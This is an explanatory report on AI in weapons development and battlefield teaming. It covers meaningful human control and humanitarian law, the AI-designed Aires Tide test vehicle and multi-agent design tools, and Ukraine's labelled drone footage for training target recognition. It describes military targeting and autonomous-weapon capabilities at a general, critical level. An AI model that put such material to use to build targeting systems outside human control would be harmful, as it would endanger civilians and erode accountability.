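# AI in weapons development and human-machine teaming on the battlefield: gains in precision and the problem of human control

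## How AI enters weapons and what human control means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does military tasks that would otherwise need a person's perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a video image or ranking possible targets. It enters weapons at five points. Engineers use it to design hardware, often with a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Programmers train target-recognition software to find and classify objects such as tanks or soldiers in sensor images. Guidance software steers weapons, sometimes only during the last stretch of the flight, called terminal guidance. Ground robots and uncrewed aircraft use AI to navigate. Commanders use decision-support systems, which gather data and propose targets or plans for a person to approve.

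Most of these uses involve human-machine teaming, in which people and software or robots each do part of a military task. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes two examples. In the "loyal wingman" concept, a pilot in a crewed jet sends uncrewed aircraft ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. In Project Maven, a US programme, software tags objects in intelligence imagery so that analysts know where to look first. Nurkin and Siegel argue that armies think too much about robots when they plan for teaming, since most interactions are with algorithms that have no physical form.

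How AI enters a weapon affects where its mistakes come to light. A flaw in a design tool will usually show up on a test stand, but one in recognition software may go unnoticed until the weapon hits the wrong target.

### What "precision" covers

Claims about the benefits of AI in weapons often rest on the word "precision", which conflates three things: the weapon hits the point it was aimed at, the object at that point is the right one to attack, and the damage spares the people and buildings around it. Hit rate, the share of launched weapons that strike the object they were aimed at, measures only the first.

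In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, distinguishes a weapon's reliability in selecting a target from its accuracy in striking that target. Both depend on a series of components, any of which can fail: the description of the target that programmers give the weapon, the sensor, the software that interprets the sensor's readings, and the strike.

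An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that an army sends 100 small drones against enemy supply trucks, on roads where civilians drive similar trucks. At first a pilot watches the drone's camera, chooses a truck and steers all the way. The pilot mistakenly chooses a civilian truck 10 times in 100, and because jamming keeps breaking the video link, only 30 drones in 100 hit the truck chosen. A software update then takes over the steering for the last stretch and raises the hit rate to 80 percent. A further update lets the software choose the truck as well, without the pilot's approval, and it chooses a civilian one 25 times in 100. If the drones hit both kinds of truck equally often, the results per 100 launches are these:

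| Version of the drone | Hit rate | Military trucks struck | Civilian trucks struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot chooses and steers | 30% | 27 | 3 |
| Pilot chooses, software steers at the end | 80% | 72 | 8 |
| Software chooses and steers | 80% | 60 | 20 |

The two updated drones have the same hit rate, but the one that chooses its own targets hits two and a half times as many civilian trucks. Better steering alone also raises the number of civilian trucks hit, from 3 to 8, because the drone now hits more of the trucks chosen by mistake. The table doesn't count harm to bystanders. An accurate weapon can destroy its target with less explosive, which reduces the danger to them, but a warhead that lands exactly on a military truck in a crowded street still harms people nearby.

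Software can make errors even after it has done well in tests. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, so the program learned to detect snow. It classified new pictures correctly when they followed the same pattern, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A truck classifier trained on one season's footage could fail in the same way, and testing it on more footage from that season would not reveal the problem.

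### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three main duties on people who plan or launch attacks. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, which requires identifying the target correctly. Proportionality forbids attacks that the attacker should expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete military advantage. Precaution is the duty to take every feasible step to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing that endanger them least, warning them where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the likely harm is excessive. Queguiner, in an ICRC article on precautions, adds that the defending side must also take precautions, and that the rules use flexible wording because some mistakes are inevitable.

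A sharper camera helps only partly with these duties, since much of the knowledge they require is about circumstances. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a civilian truck becomes one only while it serves the enemy's military effort, for instance by carrying soldiers to the front, and only if destroying it then offers a definite advantage. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands gains legal protection within seconds, but the ICRC warns that a weapon's sensors may register much the same movement when a soldier is about to fire.

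The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision, whatever technical tasks they hand to machines. If a weapon selects its own targets, its user must judge in advance the lawfulness of every strike it might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on place, duration and type of target. States have not agreed on a treaty setting such limits. Anews reported that in November 2026 they gave UN experts two more years to work on the question.

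### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. When the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

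An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The ICRC points out that landmines fit the definition, as do some of the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Much military AI falls outside the definition, including decision-support systems, navigation software, and software that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. The supply-truck drone becomes an autonomous weapon only with the update that lets it choose the truck. A weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator set the parameters of its targets in advance, at least under the draft wording in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the working document of the UN expert group on these weapons.

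Military writers describe operators' roles by their place in a control loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop attacks that the system starts itself. When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves, monitors or stops attacks once the weapon is active. The ICRC finds that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and use them mostly where there are no civilians, though it sees armies starting to loosen those limits.

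Supervising a weapon while it operates is not always practical. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, write in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that an enemy can jam the link, an incoming missile can leave too little time, and there can be more machines or data than a person can follow. In such cases, people have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and how long the weapon may operate and by setting conditions under which it must abort. They note that this makes it far more important to foresee what could go wrong.

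Even a human in the loop may control very little. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. How strong this bias is, and under what conditions, has to be tested by experiment. Another reason is that the job may be designed to give the operator little control. Diplomats call human control "nominal" when an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, without giving that person enough time, understanding or power to affect the result. Such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", an existing term that Boardman and McNeish use for a person who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

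### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", a demand for more than nominal control, entered the debate in April 2013 with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British organisation that works to limit the harm from weapons. The paper responded to an ambiguity in British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note had judged this lawful if the controlling system could apply the legal principles properly. In June 2013, in a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces, a minister repeated the promise and explained that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive system runs in automatic mode.

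Article 36 had already argued that setting a weapon's parameters is not enough for human control, because nobody envisages a weapon without human-set parameters. It said the operator and planners also need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, so one approval cannot cover a long series of them. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must, at a minimum, be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

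The argument about parameters stemmed from a disagreement about the law itself. The ministry treated distinction and proportionality as hard problems that a sufficiently advanced machine might one day solve. Article 36 replied that proportionality cannot be computed, because no formula fixes how much civilian harm is excessive, and that the law works by holding people to judgements they were free to make differently. The ministry's case was stronger for simple settings. It said in its note that some autonomy was probably achievable already where targets are easy to tell apart and little else is around. Article 36 acknowledged that such weapons were in service but objected that British doctrine did not define how simple the setting had to be.

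Neither side had a worked-out theory of control, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's argument, in the philosophy of free will, that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a potent drug may not respond to reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to them through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the decision process and derive two conditions, both necessary for meaningful control.

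The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, the system must register children at the target if they are present and not if they are absent, and the attack must change accordingly. The snow-detecting program does not meet this condition even when its answers are right. The supply-truck drone meets it only while soldiers alone drive such trucks, and fails once families start to flee in them. Perfect reliability is not required, but someone has to decide how reliable the system must be and whose reasons count, and the theory leaves both questions open to dispute.

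The tracing condition requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody satisfies this condition if the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

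Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control. Control also does not always require a person at the trigger, though scholars dispute this. Peter Asaro and others hold that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues instead that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control without any operator at that moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance but doubt that procedures secure it. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how well it resists tampering and whether staff can switch it off, and may not know these things despite an official duty to know them.

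The phrase "meaningful human control" is widely used, but Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. The United States uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), a NATO research group has moved away from focusing on the single operator. It regards control as part of a whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations, which needs attention throughout a system's life. This view is probably more realistic, but it also involves more people, which can make it harder to establish who is responsible.

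### Four questions for any case

Four questions make it possible to check a particular weapon or strike against these ideas. They combine Article 36's requirements and the tracing condition with dimensions of control that NATO researchers developed and Boardman and McNeish describe, including the time available and the ability to change what the system does.

1. What did the person know? This covers the situation at the target and also the system: what its output rested on, and where it tends to fail.
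2. How long did they have? A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a missile is approaching a ship, and far too little to find out whether a building is still a barracks.
3. Could they stop it? They needed a working link, a command that took effect in time, and real freedom to refuse.
4. Who answers for it? A signature on an order settles little if the person who signed had no means of understanding what the system would do.

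## Aires Tide, a test vehicle designed with AI

Aires Tide is an 11-foot metal cone that US nuclear weapons laboratories designed with the help of AI and made on a 3D printer. It is a flight test vehicle, not a weapon, and carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) describes it as a concept demonstrator that the laboratories do not intend for production. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories developed it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, a production site. All four work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads.

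NNSA (2026) presents Aires Tide as the first tangible result of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of the programme's 26 published challenges focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Some of these are protective, such as tracing radioactive material to its source. Others concern the arsenal itself: searching the archives of old weapons tests, automatically steering laboratory experiments, and speeding the handover from weapon designers to manufacturers. Sandia dates the start of Aires Tide to October 2025, shortly before President Trump signed the order creating Genesis on 24 November.

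### The design loop

Engineers usually design a part by drawing a version, simulating how it behaves, revising the drawing based on the results and repeating the process. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that his team connected an AI model to the simulation tools so that it could run this cycle itself. In his example, an engineer specifies that a structure must hold the payload in a certain place without heating up in flight, and the AI runs simulations, compares the results and proposes several options.

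The whole vehicle went through a larger version of the same loop, which NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), described in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* for the defence website War on the Rocks. Engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, and the computer generated thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the AI then repeatedly refined the remaining designs, and people made the final selection and checked it against the original requirements.

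Williams calls AI the vehicle's principal designer. Sandia gives it a smaller role, crediting AI tools with the internal shape and structure, including the placement of sensors and power connections, and with helping researchers manage heat and stress. Sandia does not list the outer cone among the AI's contributions. Even so, the AI did more than vary a finished plan, because the position of every component affects how the vehicle heats, bends and shakes.

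### How AI agents divide the work

The laboratories have published few details of the software behind Aires Tide. Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of loop more fully in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*. Their system, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), comes from the same three laboratories. They tested it on fluid-flow problems from fusion energy research and do not present it as the Aires Tide tool.

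MADA has three agents, which are language models that can call other software. A scientist describes the goal in ordinary language, along with the quantities that may vary and their limits. The geometry agent turns the description into a mesh, the grid of cells on which a simulation does its calculations. The inverse design agent, which works backwards from the desired result to a design that might produce it, proposes a first batch of candidates. The job management agent sends these to the supercomputer, tracks which runs have finished or failed, and collects the output. The inverse design agent then ranks the results and proposes the next batch. The cycle repeats until the results stop improving or the scientist ends it.

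Splitting the work this way keeps each agent's instructions short and relevant, but every handover adds some delay and can cause misunderstanding. Menon and colleagues also found that agents made fewer errors when each tool did one narrow task and rejected invalid values.

In the largest trial, MADA managed about 1,800 simulations. It began with 200 spread widely over the possible designs and picked the two best. It then proposed four more studies. Two would each refine one of the leading designs, and the other two would test whether the settings that suited one design also worked when combined with certain features of the other. The best design in the trial came from one of these combination studies, the smallest of the four at 60 runs, and a search that only refined the early leader would have missed it.

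People still had to approve each follow-on study. The team had tried letting the agents run without approval, but the agents wasted computer time on badly conceived runs.

### Why surrogate models save time

Even a well-organised search is slow if every candidate design needs a full simulation. A surrogate model avoids most of that work. Engineers run many full simulations of different designs and train a neural network to predict the results from the design alone. For each new design, the network estimates the result from patterns in those examples instead of solving the equations of heat or motion again.

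For one of MADA's tests, the researchers used a surrogate trained on 1,024 full simulations. A full simulation took about 30 minutes, while the surrogate took about 10 milliseconds, roughly 180,000 times faster. The surrogate's average error was below 5 percent on designs of the same kind outside its training data.

That ratio overstates the saving because it leaves out the time needed to produce the training examples. Suppose an engineer wants to compare 10,000 designs. Simulating them all one after another would take 5,000 hours. With a surrogate, the 1,024 training simulations take 512 hours, the 10,000 predictions take under two minutes, and full simulations of the best 20 designs take another 10 hours. The total is about a tenth of the original, not counting the time to train the network. If the engineer had only 500 designs to compare, building the surrogate would take longer than simulating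 them directly, though it could still save time overall if colleagues reused it for later projects.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Aires Tide. SIGNAL Media reports that El Capitan ran all the modelling of heat flow and vibration, which suggests that much of the work relied on full simulations.

### Printing and flight

The team printed a carbon-fibre prototype in January 2026 and made the final version from Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy mainly of nickel and chromium. The printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the required pattern with lasers, and repeats. To save time, the engineers divided the cone into seven pieces that fitted inside one another. According to War on the Rocks, the nested pieces stood only 18 inches high, while the assembled cone measured 11 feet. Sandia puts the printing time at under six days, and SIGNAL Media at four or five.

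Accounts of the flights differ. NNSA reports two successful tests in May, in which scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet at Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Sandia Lab News mentions one drop, on 19 May, of a half-size version. SIGNAL Media reports that the engineers dropped two smaller versions from a balloon and recovered one. Most likely, two reduced-scale vehicles flew and Sandia described only one of the drops, perhaps the one whose vehicle it recovered. None of the three accounts reports a flight by the full-size metal cone, which Sandia sent to Washington for display on the National Mall.

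The drops were also gentle compared with Aires Tide's intended job. An object falling from a balloon at 32,000 feet, about the height of a cruising airliner, gets nowhere near as fast or as hot as a warhead re-entering the atmosphere. The drops could show that the vehicle fell stably and that its sensors recorded shock and vibration. Vigil (2026), in *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, describes a separate test in which Sandia used a sounding rocket, a small research rocket, to get data from actual re-entry.

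### Checking the savings

The laboratories and NNSA say that Aires Tide took five months when such work normally takes about two years, that this was seven times faster, and that it cost a fifteenth as much. All three claims come from the organisations that built the vehicle or paid for it, and the first two do not match. Going from two years to five months is only about five times faster. For a five-month project to be seven times faster, the usual time would have to be almost three years. NNSA compares Aires Tide with "traditional manufacturing", so its figure may cover production alone, but it gives no baseline.

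The five months also end in March, before the drop tests. The period from October to the drop on 19 May is roughly seven months. If the usual two years include a first flight, the project was still three to four times faster.

The cost figure is harder to check. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, applied the factor of 15 to producing the vehicles. Williams puts a conventional test vehicle at $1 million to $2 million, so a fifteenth would be roughly $70,000 to $130,000. He expects a smaller saving, perhaps tenfold, on each flight test. The two figures may measure different things. Neither comes with a breakdown, so we can't tell whether they include a share of the preparations, such as the most of a year that an industry team spent installing its AI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The comparison is also between a demonstrator that has not yet flown on a missile and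 existing test vehicles that already do.

Most of the published detail links the gain to printing rather than to AI. Printing the pieces together saved the labour of making them one by one, and the process wastes little metal, but neither advantage requires AI. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the job would "take us forever" with standard manufacturing.

AI mainly saved engineers time. Turner complained that under the old method, engineers spent nearly all their time setting up simulations. MADA gives some idea of the possible saving. It ran and analysed 40 designs in about 40 minutes, which Menon and colleagues estimate would typically take a specialist days. The best of the 40 improved on the starting design by about 10 percent. But much of the saving came from automating routine work, which ordinary software can also do to some extent. In the researchers' comparison with a standard mathematical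 search method, MADA had mixed results. On one task, all five MADA runs found the best design, while many of the standard searches got stuck on worse ones. On another, all five MADA runs settled on a good design but missed the best.

A fair test of AI's contribution would have two teams design the same vehicle, one with AI and one without, and print both designs on the same machine. The accounts of Aires Tide include no such comparison. Even with one, the effects of AI and printing would be hard to separate completely, because a printer can make intricate shapes that a machinist cannot, and AI makes it practical to search through them.

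### Far from the training data

A surrogate model is least reliable on designs unlike any that came before, which are the ones engineers would most like to use it for. For example, a model trained on simulations of metal brackets between 2 and 5 millimetres thick, none of which buckled, has no examples from which to learn that thin metal buckles. It will return a result for a 1-millimetre bracket just as quickly, but it may rate the bracket as light and strong even if it would buckle.

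Turner similarly told Tegler (2026), in *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development*, that an aircraft company with decades of data on winglets, the upturned tips of wings, can probably get a very accurate prediction for a new winglet. He said the real test is a case the data do not cover, where an error rate as low as 4 percent would be "astounding". Luminary Cloud, which sells such models, advertises errors within 1 percent, depending on the data. Both claims can be right, because the average error on designs close to the training data is a poor guide to the error on a design far from it.

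Erica Briscoe, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, doubts that these models will soon handle whole weapons or vehicles. She told Tegler that in the near term they are more likely to work for simple parts than for complex systems with moving parts and controls. Every feature a designer can vary multiplies the number of possible designs, and 3D printing adds many such features. She said this makes it very hard to claim that a design is the best.

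The usual safeguard, which Menon and colleagues recommend, is to use the surrogate to find promising designs and then check the best with full simulations. This catches designs that the surrogate overrated, but not good ones that it wrongly rejected. Another approach is to have the model estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. Flexcompute (2026), a simulation company, built such estimates into a model for the arms and space company Northrop Grumman. The model predicts how a thruster's exhaust pushes on nearby spacecraft during docking, and Flexcompute says it could cut preparation for a mission by a factor of up to 100.

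Elsewhere in the defence industry, AI-driven design has mostly yet to produce results. Northrop Grumman also worked with Luminary on a model for designing thruster nozzles, but Luminary's co-founder told Tegler in an article published in March 2026 that the work had not yet led to any hardware. He said his company was working with as many as six other defence firms, which he would not name. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* adds that Divergent Technologies combines AI-driven design with printing and robotic assembly to speed up weapons production, and that the US Missile Defense Agency's 2026 budget includes $42.1 million for missile development using similar methods.

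Faster design also shortens only one stage of a weapon's development. Lockheed Martin is developing the Mk21A, the vehicle that will carry a warhead on the new Sentinel missile, under a contract worth more than $1 billion. According to Airforce Technology's *Lockheed Martin, USAF complete flight test of unarmed Mk21A vehicle*, the company already uses modelling and simulation to speed up the work, but it still flies the vehicle and revises the design before a formal review.

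### Control over a design

Most definitions of human control concern the use of force, and a design tool does not choose targets. Williams relies on this distinction. He welcomes AI in designing and building warheads but says the decision to use them belongs to the president alone. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that nobody in the US government is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

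Designers are also in a much better position than soldiers to exercise control. They have weeks to think, can repeat a simulation, and can reject a design without anyone being in danger. But they may lack knowledge, because when software generates thousands of options and simulations eliminate most of them, people judge only the options that met criteria written in advance. If those criteria do not require that a technician be able to inspect the inside of a part, the software will not select for designs that allow it.

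A commander who uses the weapon has to rely on its designers' understanding of it, and the tracing condition fails if nobody has that understanding. An engineer who chose a design from a shortlist may know that it passed every test without knowing why it has that shape or under what conditions it would fail. MADA's agents explain their proposals in writing, and Menon and colleagues report that this made experts more confident. That confidence helps only if the explanations are correct, and a fluent explanation could also encourage automation bias.

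Physical tests are therefore the main check, but only if they cover the conditions in which the models are weak. Errors matter more in a test vehicle than in most hardware because other engineers will use its measurements. If its structure shakes differently from a real weapon's, the readings could mislead the people designing that weapon's parts. And if design takes months instead of years, there will be pressure to shorten the testing and legal review of new weapons as well.

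There is no evidence so far that faster design has improved accuracy. Williams wants NNSA to develop weapons that are "prompt, precise, and proportional", but the flight controls on Aires Tide served to keep it stable as it fell, and the laboratories report nothing about hitting an aim point. Cheaper test flights could plausibly help indirectly by yielding more data on heat and vibration, which could lead to parts that fail less often in flight and so raise the hit rate. Choosing the right target, however, depends on intelligence and, increasingly, on recognition software trained on images from the battlefield.

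## Training target recognition on Ukrainian combat footage

Target-recognition software learns from pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. Ukraine has collected millions of such pictures from drones over the front. In March 2026, Ukraine began opening them to allies that want to train military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

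### From drone video to an alert

The work began in 2022 with volunteers who later became the Defence Ministry's Avengers team. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the volunteers labelled footage from fixed cameras beside main roads and trained software to recognise passing Russian vehicles. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles used those roads, and the software lost much of its value. The team switched to drone video, in which objects appear at many more sizes, angles and resolutions.

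Raw video is plentiful. By December 2024, a separate non-profit system called OCHI had stored 2 million hours from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. Labelled video is harder to come by because someone has to mark and name each object in a frame. The Avengers team relied on volunteers and private companies for much of this work and gave them common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that the quality of the labels matters far more than the quality of the model. If labellers mark tractors as armoured vehicles, the software will learn to do the same.

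In training, the software predicts the location and type of each object, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times over the whole set of pictures. The Avengers team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model for all kinds.

The team tests its models on footage not used in training. This is essential with video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a model tested on frames from its training footage could score well by memorising. The test set includes tanks in unusual colours, behind bushes and under anti-drone nets. Pictures of hidden tanks mainly show how many tanks the software misses, although CSIS says the set helps to assess false alarms. To measure false alarms, the team would also need plenty of footage of tractors, wrecks,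 civilian cars and empty fields.

A US Army aviator who spent six months working with Ukrainian forces described the finished system for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator watches about 30 live feeds while the Avengers software scans many more in the background. When the software detects a probable vehicle, it alerts the operator, who looks at the image and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "personnel" or "unknown". The operator then publishes the object, with its coordinates and the time, on the shared map in Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. A local commander can then order an attack.

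Developers add new footage from the front to the training set, retrain the models and send out updates. The cycle can be quick. Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, takes about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. Its developers then update every station remotely.

### Who can train on the footage

Avengers Labs is the ministry's main platform for outside developers. It holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Ukrainian companies can apply for a licence if they have no ties to Russia and are not under sanctions.

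A ministry official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that companies submit their training code to a secure platform, which runs it on the footage, and that they cannot copy or extract the images. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its product, such as video from a similar camera at a similar altitude.

A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the US company Palantir. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes an initial collection of ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The aim is to build interceptors that find and destroy such targets automatically. Developers must pass a security check, and by June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the ministry's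 *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Telling military targets from civilian objects is easier in the air than on the ground, since few civilian objects in a wartime sky look like a Shahed. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Palantir may keep or reuse the data, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026).

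Britain became the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs under an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. In return, it offered Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Germany had made a similar arrangement for Delta data in April, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. One of the first British projects turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases from protesters and spies, and another develops low-power chips for drones. But a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets.

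In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, they too must work inside the platform, and Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its soldiers. Because of the delay, British companies probably train on footage of slightly outdated camouflage.

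These arrangements protect military secrets, but they divide the knowledge that human control depends on. The ministry selects and labels the footage, a company writes the code, and an army decides where to use the software. If a labelling error led the software to mistake ambulances for troop carriers, the company might have trouble finding the cause, and a commander would be even less likely to find it. To meet the tracing condition, at least one person would need information from all three organisations.

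### What the 70 percent figure leaves out

The ministry says that software trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, notes that nobody outside the system has audited these numbers. It also calls the 70 percent a "hit rate", but the figure is the software's recall, the share of real targets it finds, and does not measure how often weapons hit them.

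The Modern War Institute article applies the figure more narrowly, to vehicles and equipment visible in the processed video. On that reading, it excludes infantry and anything the drones did not film. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many targets there were. The ministry has not explained its method, but if it used human analysts to count the targets, the calculation left out any that both the analysts and the software missed, and the true recall is lower.

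The more serious omission is false alarms. Software that flagged every object in every frame would have a recall of 100 percent and be useless. Evaluating the software therefore requires two more measures: the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets it flags as targets, and the share of flagged objects that really are targets. Engineers call the second measure "precision", but it does not measure how accurately a weapon strikes.

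Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, 100 of them military. The software finds 90 percent of the military objects, which gives 90 correct alarms. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, which gives 198 false alarms. Under a third of the 288 alarms are correct.

The first row of this table repeats the example. The second uses the ministry's recall of 70 percent, and the third shows the original software on a stretch of front where half the objects are military. The false-alarm rate is assumed to be 2 percent in every row.

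| Setting | Military objects in 10,000 | Recall | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly civilian area | 100 | 90% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Mostly civilian area | 100 | 70% | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| Front line | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

At the front, 98 percent of the software's alarms are correct, but in the civilian area only 31 percent are, so good results in one place don't predict good results in the other. To raise the civilian figure to 90 percent without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

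The software gives each detection a confidence score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by the developers. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets. The scores are easy to misread. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press for its article *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each. These percentages appear to be confidence scores. Only a test against known answers can show whether detections with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time.

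Published false-alarm figures can be just as ambiguous. CSIS puts Zvook's false-positive rate at 1.6 percent but does not say what that is a percentage of. It could mean that 1.6 percent of the system's alarms are false, which would be excellent. It could also mean that 1.6 percent of all harmless sounds set off an alarm, in which case most alarms could be false, because microphones pick up far more cars and birds than missiles.

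The harm a false alarm does depends on whether a person checks it before the system acts. When an operator checks each alert, most false alarms should waste only a little time. But the ministry also lists a use in which an uncrewed system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes an attack, the system is an autonomous weapon, and each of the 198 false alarms could become a strike on the wrong object. The Modern War Institute says such systems remain uncommon, and a spokesperson for Brave1, the government's defence innovation body, says that a human always authorises drone strikes.

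### When conditions change

Even a complete set of test scores would measure performance only under the conditions tested. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary and infrared cameras, and a distant tank may cover only a few pixels. Software that recognises tanks by shape may keep flagging a burnt-out one because much of its outline remains. New equipment may not resemble anything in the training set.

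An anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He expected the software to improve. He gave no numbers, but his account is compatible with the ministry's figure, which implies that the software misses three targets in ten.

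Independent measurements are rare because military images are usually secret. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available recognition models, most of them trained on everyday photographs, on 3,316 frames of new military footage from snowy Norway and rainy France. The models only had to find people and vehicles. The best one approached 30 percent in average precision, which doesn't mean that it found 30 percent of the objects, because the score combines the share of objects found, the share of alarms that are correct and how closely the software outlines each object. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage taken from the ground. All the models performed poorly on small objects seen from above,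 which is the view most drones have.

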